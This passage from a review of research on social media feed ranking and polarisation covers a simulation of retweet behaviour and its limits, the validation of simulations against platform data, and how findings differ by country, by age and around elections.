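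The model predicted users' behaviour better than repeating the previous month's values did in 54 of 55 months. It was less accurate about separation between audiences, with a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and real values. It also covers only very active users, because the researchers kept only those who retweeted at least once in every month of the year. This left between about 7,400 and 9,400 users in any month.

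Pisani and colleagues hold constant what the prominent accounts post and don't let users influence each other or discover new accounts. Their simulation therefore adds up individual responses without the feedback that makes platform-wide effects hard to predict. The fall in separation also follows partly from the model's set-up, because ranking steers people towards accounts that similar users retweet, so removing it will tend to mix audiences. More mixing need not reduce hostility, and it did not in the like-minded trial on Facebook.

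Condom-Tibau and colleagues warn that simulations often depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Researchers can build confidence in a simulation by checking its predictions against what happens on a real platform. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a model of how false stories spread that incorporated experimental results on how fact-checking labels reduce sharing. It predicted that X's Community Notes would barely reduce exposure, because large accounts spread a story before a note appears. Later observational research found that the notes were too slow to reduce engagement with misinformation much, so the experiments on individuals had made the remedy look more effective than it was.

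### Other countries, ages and times

Most of the political trials took place in the United States, with adults who already used the platform, and many ran close to an election. Results can change with the setting. Budak and colleagues note that people in Bosnia and Herzegovina whom researchers paid to leave Facebook came to view people outside their own group less positively. The American trials found no such effect on feelings towards the other party. Perhaps Facebook gave Bosnians contact with people they rarely met in daily life.

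*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) found that most studies linked heavier digital media use to more polarisation, but that the associations varied by country in studies comparing political systems. A measure of hostility between two parties also means little in a country with eight, so researchers may even need to measure a different outcome there.

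Budak and colleagues expect worse harms outside the United States and Western Europe, partly because platforms invest less in moderation there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding and dealing with false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went to countries other than the US. The company offered its services in 110 languages but had staff reviewing content in 70. The same ranking may therefore do more damage in some countries than in others, but few trials have tested this. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that platforms have been withdrawing data access and cooperation, particularly in the Global South, so the places where harm may be greatest are among the hardest to study.

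The timing of a trial could bias its results in either direction. During an election campaign, feeds contain more political posts for a new ranking to reorder, but people also hear about politics from many other sources and may already have made up their minds.

Results from adults may not apply to children either. According to research that Felton cites, most adolescents in the United States and Britain join social media before they are 13, when habits and friendships may be easier to change. Australia's ban on social media for children affects a whole age group at once, so it could reveal effects that spread through friends, which trials of individual teenagers miss. But because the ban removes entire platforms, it will not show whether changing how they rank content would have been enough.
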